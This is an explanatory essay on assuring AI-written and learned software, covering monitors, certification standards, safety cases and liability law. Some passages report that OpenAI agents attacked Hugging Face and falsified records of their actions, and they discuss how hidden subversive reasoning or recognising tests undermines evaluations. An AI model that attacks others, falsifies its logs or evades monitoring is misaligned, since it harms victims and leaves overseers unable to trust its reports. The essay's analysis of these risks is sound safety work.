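Tests and monitors can also give false reassurance. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare practice's software, which coding agents had written for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Several monitors checked that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nobody got a warning. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 80 of 100 checks passed and the other 20 never ran, it would show a pass rate of 100%.

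A monitor caused the most serious incident. It misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted the practice's operations. A switch in a Simplex system could cause similar trouble if its simple controller weren't safe to use at any time. The operator learned to test her checks by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the check failed. This is a single case, and the operator had helped create the system under study, but such failures are possible even if the case isn't typical. A hand-written monitor could fail in the same ways.

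### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to AI systems in general. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one "equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee". Three components produce the guarantee:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
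- A verifier provides a proof, or a comparable assurance such as a limit on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If possible, it should also err on the side of caution by including more outcomes than can really occur. For the lift that must stop before the top of the shaft, an engineer would assume the worst brakes that the maintenance rules allow.

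The obvious objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the world or a formal definition of harm. Proving that an assistant's emails never hurt anyone would require predicting how each recipient will react and defining "hurt". Krentsel and colleagues' argument about the two gaps supports this objection. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, also supports it, concluding that a world model's predictive accuracy isn't enough to show that it is safe. A system that searches for the best plan may find one that works only because of a mistake in the model. Feldt's evolved braking programs exploited such a mistake when they made the simulator overflow.

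Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", since how much detail it needs depends on the specification and how the system is used. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn models that people can formally analyze and whose error they can measure, though this is a research proposal rather than a working system.

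The reply is convincing for narrow domains. Rule D, for example, needs a model of doors and motors but not of passengers. Nuclear weapons are a more serious example, because accidental detonation can be defined precisely, unlike "harm" in general. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), designers prevented it with isolation and simple mechanical devices and avoided using software for this purpose. There were a few serious accidents, including those at Palomares and Thule, but none caused a nuclear detonation.

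The reply works for a general-purpose assistant only if the developer first narrows what the assistant can do. A company could let it propose bank transfers and prove that no payment above a set amount goes through without a person's approval. That proof would require a model of the payment software but not of human psychology. It wouldn't show that the assistant's financial advice was sound, or that the person approving the payment had read that advice.

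## What do safety standards and liability law require?

Before an aircraft or a lift carries passengers, its maker usually has to convince somebody outside the company that it is safe, and safety standards govern how this is done. Liability law governs who pays after an accident, which a court may have to decide. Most of the safety standards were developed for hand-written software, and they depend on a reviewer being able to read the program.

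### Tracing requirements to code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to level E, where it would not affect safety. It lists objectives that the developer must meet, 71 at level A and 26 at level D, but does not set a permitted failure rate.

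Several of these objectives require developers to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose the requirement for a lift is "start the motor only if the door is shut and either a call is waiting or the maintenance switch is on". A reviewer can compare that sentence with the line of code that carries it out. If she finds code that serves no requirement, the developer must remove it or justify it. The routine that destroyed Ariane 5 had no use after lift-off on that rocket, so a reviewer who tried to trace it to Ariane 5's own requirements might well have questioned it.

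### Four tests for one decision

At level A the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). In the lift requirement, the whole "if" is a decision, and it contains three conditions, each of which is either true or false. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Door shut | Call waiting | Maintenance switch on | Motor starts |
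|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the door, tests 1 and 3 only in the call, and tests 3 and 4 only in the switch. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. For a decision with 20 separate conditions, MC/DC needs at least 21 tests, while trying every combination would take about a million.

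Level B requires only that the tests make each decision come out both true and false. Suppose the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement has "and", so that the motor starts if the door is shut or a call is waiting or the switch is on. A tester could run test 1 and then a test with the door open, no call and the switch off. The faulty program gives the right result both times, although it would start the lift with its door open whenever somebody called it. MC/DC requires the tester to make each condition true on its own, including a call with the door open, which exposes the mistake.

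But MC/DC can miss a condition that the programmer left out of the code. If the programmer forgot the door, the remaining decision has two conditions, and covering them doesn't require a test with the door open. DO-178C addresses this by having testers derive their tests from the requirements, which mention the door.

### Why weights defeat both demands

Suppose a neural network decides when the motor starts. The developer can easily trace its source code to a requirement such as "calculate the network's output", and a handful of tests covers the code because it has hardly any decision points. The developer could meet both demands without the reviewer learning what the motor does when the door is open.

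To trace the behaviour, an engineer would have to find the weights that implement "only if the door is shut" and explain what all the other weights do. She could do this for the passenger counter, which has two weights, but not for a traffic sign network with 1.8 million.

In 2018 Youcheng Sun and colleagues proposed coverage measures for neural networks based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), treating each neuron as a condition that is true when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. But no requirement refers to an individual neuron, so a test showing that a neuron can change the output doesn't show whether it should.

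*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the engineering society SAE, explains how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI.

### Evidence about data and training

The newer rules ask for evidence about how the developer made the network and where she intends to use it. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the work would go roughly like this:

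1. The developer defines the operating limits, such as daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a certain range of approach angles. Something in the aircraft has to detect when it leaves them.
2. She shows that the data cover those limits, that the labels are accurate, and where the images came from. She keeps the final test images away from training.
3. She records the architecture, loss, optimiser and random seed, so that somebody else can repeat the training.
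4. She estimates how well the network generalises, meaning how well it does on images it hasn't seen.
5. She repeats the tests on the computer that will fly, because moving a network to another chip can change its answers.

A standard result in statistics gives an idea of what the fourth step can deliver. If the network gets a share *m* of *n* independent new images wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate *e* satisfies

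*e* ≤ *m* + √(ln 20 / (2*n*))

If a network makes errors on 2% of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is at most about 3.2%. Reducing the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million images. This bound holds only for images from the same source as the test images, which is why the operating limits matter. Such error rates are far from one failure in a billion hours, so in a critical role the network would still need a pilot or a verified backup, as in Sha's Simplex arrangement.

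The pilots' association ECA objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure, and denies that the label "AI" justifies a lower level of control. Evidence about a network's data and training doesn't meet that demand, because it can show that the network rarely fails but doesn't explain to an accident investigator why a particular failure happened.

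### The state of the rules in late 2026

In aviation, the rules are still drafts. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed a general framework of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to fit the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this framework into the regulations for each field of aviation.

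The stakes depend on how far people can intervene. In its 2026 account of its approach, EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person (level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (level 2), and AI that may operate with little or no human intervention in real time (level 3). Its March 2024 concept paper covered the first two levels, and only for models that stop learning before approval.

A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) describes the development lifecycle at the core of the standard. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. The target appears to have moved to December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists supporting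 documents that aren't due until June 2027. One of them is a gap analysis for reinforcement learning, so a standard for this kind of training will probably take longer.

The car industry is further along. ISO 26262 is its general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, extends it to AI. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) lists the added requirements. A manufacturer must document the conditions in which the AI works safely and show that the car restricts the AI to those conditions while driving. It must also account for the origin and quality of the training data and produce evidence that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

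With a neural network, the older methods lack a readable link between a requirement and the part of the software that fulfils it. The same article instead explains the need for a new document by claiming that ISO 26262 assumes deterministic software and that machine learning breaks this assumption, but a frozen network is normally deterministic too.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, and many sector-specific standards build on it. It uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment in continuous use, SIL 1 permits fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one in 100 million. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2010 edition advises against AI above SIL 1. This advice covers only the use of AI to correct faults, and a developer can still depart from it if she justifies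 her choice to the assessor. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German commission on safety standards, found no usable information in IEC 61508 on how to deal with AI.

A third edition was still in development when voting closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists it as expected in early 2027. The new edition relies on three classes of AI technology from a technical report that ISO and IEC published in 2024. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II they also need additional methods, which are already known. Nobody has identified adequate methods for class III.

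The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the new edition to class I, and to class II together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026. For class III, it applies safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. The two-weight passenger counter could plausibly be class I. A large language model looks like class III, so a manufacturer could certify the hardware it runs on but not its behavior.

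### What a safety case contains

A different approach requires the developer to argue that the system as a whole is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

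For the ten-floor building, with a neural network sending the lifts and a verified interlock working the motors and doors, the main claim could be that no lift will move with its doors open during normal use. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every motor command passes through the interlock | Wiring diagram and inspection | A bypass that a technician left in place |
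| The interlock never starts a motor while it has a door recorded as open | The proof of rule D | A gap between the proof and the installed code |
| Nothing interrupts the interlock between its check and its action | Review of the code and its lock | A later update that adds an interrupt |
| The record matches the real door | Failure data for two separate sensors | A fault that affects both sensors |

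The table omits the network because the argument holds whatever the network outputs. A claim about average waiting times would also need evidence about the network. The third column matters most to a reviewer, who can ask whether anyone has checked each entry.

A safety case can also be worthless, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find an argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and blamed them partly on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

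### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI applied this idea to training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation need not amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", admitting that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match. The guidelines also don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

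The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Some of the rules address what went wrong in July. Because some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their actions, developers would keep such records in storage that nobody can alter. The training run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time.

Other rules address the weakness that the Nimrod review exposed. According to 卜's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. However, all of these people work for OpenAI, which has strong commercial reasons to continue.

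The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that completing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is also uneasy about how it enumerates risks. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about what the model will try next, and there may be many more blocked attempts than successful ones to learn from.

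In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement those cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
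- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The four claims depend on one another. If subversive reasoning isn't detectable, a clean record of internal use is poor evidence that no attempts took place. The evaluations are also weak evidence if the model can recognise them as tests. The support for all four claims is much weaker than the proof for the interlock. Still, each claim is specific enough for an outsider to dispute, and Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

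### Matthias's argument about blame

Standards apply before an accident. Matthias was concerned with what happens afterwards, and his argument runs as follows:

1. People can justly be blamed for what a machine does only if they had control over it.
2. Having control over a machine requires being able to predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, including its maker and its operator.
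4. So nobody can justly be blamed for what it does.

He called the result a responsibility gap. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't fit them.

The second step is the weakest because it relies on prediction being the only kind of control. The interlock enforces rule D even though nobody can predict which lift the network will send. If a manufacturer knew of the danger and left out the interlock, it had control over the resulting harm, and people can reasonably blame the manufacturer.

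The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, not on the technology. Makers decide to release machines they cannot predict, and the rest of us decide whether to accept that and on what terms. Similarly, we hold drunk drivers responsible because they chose to drive, even though they may have had no real control at the moment of the crash.

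Johnson's reply works well for reckless releases, but less well when the decision to release was a good one. Suppose a driverless taxi injures a cyclist through an error that nobody foresaw, and its fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would. Releasing it was reasonable, so pointing to the release doesn't identify anyone who did wrong. Nobody is to blame for the injury, just as when a well-made and well-maintained brake snaps. Such cases existed before learned software, which probably makes them more common.

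In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that people had been discussing several gaps under one name. They distinguished four, shown here with examples of what might help:

| Gap | What is missing | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | Clear duties before release, so that neglecting them is a fault |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain to those affected why it happened | Reliable records and systems that their users can understand |
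| Public accountability | An official who can answer to the public for a decision | Outside audits and published findings |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm and are able to do it | Training, and the authority to stop a system |

This is why a single remedy tends to disappoint. Better interpretability tools could help a hospital tell a patient why its software missed a tumour, but might still leave the patient with nobody to blame. The veto held by OpenAI's senior reviewers makes particular people responsible for preventing harm, but doesn't give outsiders the explanation they want. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and at least one person involved understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

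### Compensation without fault

An injured cyclist may care less about who was at fault than about who pays the hospital, and the law can decide who pays without finding anyone at fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The EU has had such a rule since 1985.

The maker can cover its liability under this rule without predicting any particular accident. Suppose a company has 10,000 lifts in service and expects one injury a year, at a cost of €200,000. It can cover this by charging €20 a year for each lift. It only needs to know how often accidents happen, and developers of learned software can often find that out.

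The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. This applies whether the software is built into a machine, downloaded or used over the internet. The 1985 directive had left software's status in dispute. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody was at fault.

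Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is close to Johnson's argument and, on compensation, the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

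Suppose a lift controller can learn how long to keep the doors open. To reduce the average wait, it gradually shortens the time, and three months after installation a door closes on a slow passenger and breaks her wrist. A court could find that the controller was already defective when sold because it could learn dangerous settings, even if the manufacturer argues that the doors were safe at the time. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply an update needed for safety. If learning substantially changes a product, the law treats it as a new product from the date of the change.

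The passenger would have trouble proving what was wrong with the weights. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the passenger shows that it is likely. It also presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement.

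One defence nearly restores Matthias's gap. A manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer could argue that nobody could have discovered what a network would do with one unusual input. But researchers have known for years that networks fail on unusual inputs, and the test is whether existing knowledge made the defect discoverable, not whether the developer foresaw it. Courts will have to decide whether the defect is the specific failure or the network's general tendency to fail on unusual inputs.

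The directive also covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. Matthias's executive, stuck on the 34th floor, couldn't claim compensation for his missed meeting. Only individuals can claim, so a company attacked as Hugging Face was in July 2026 couldn't use the directive. Another obstacle in that case would be that OpenAI's agents were in an internal test rather than on the market. Such victims have to rely on contracts or on national rules, many of which still require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.
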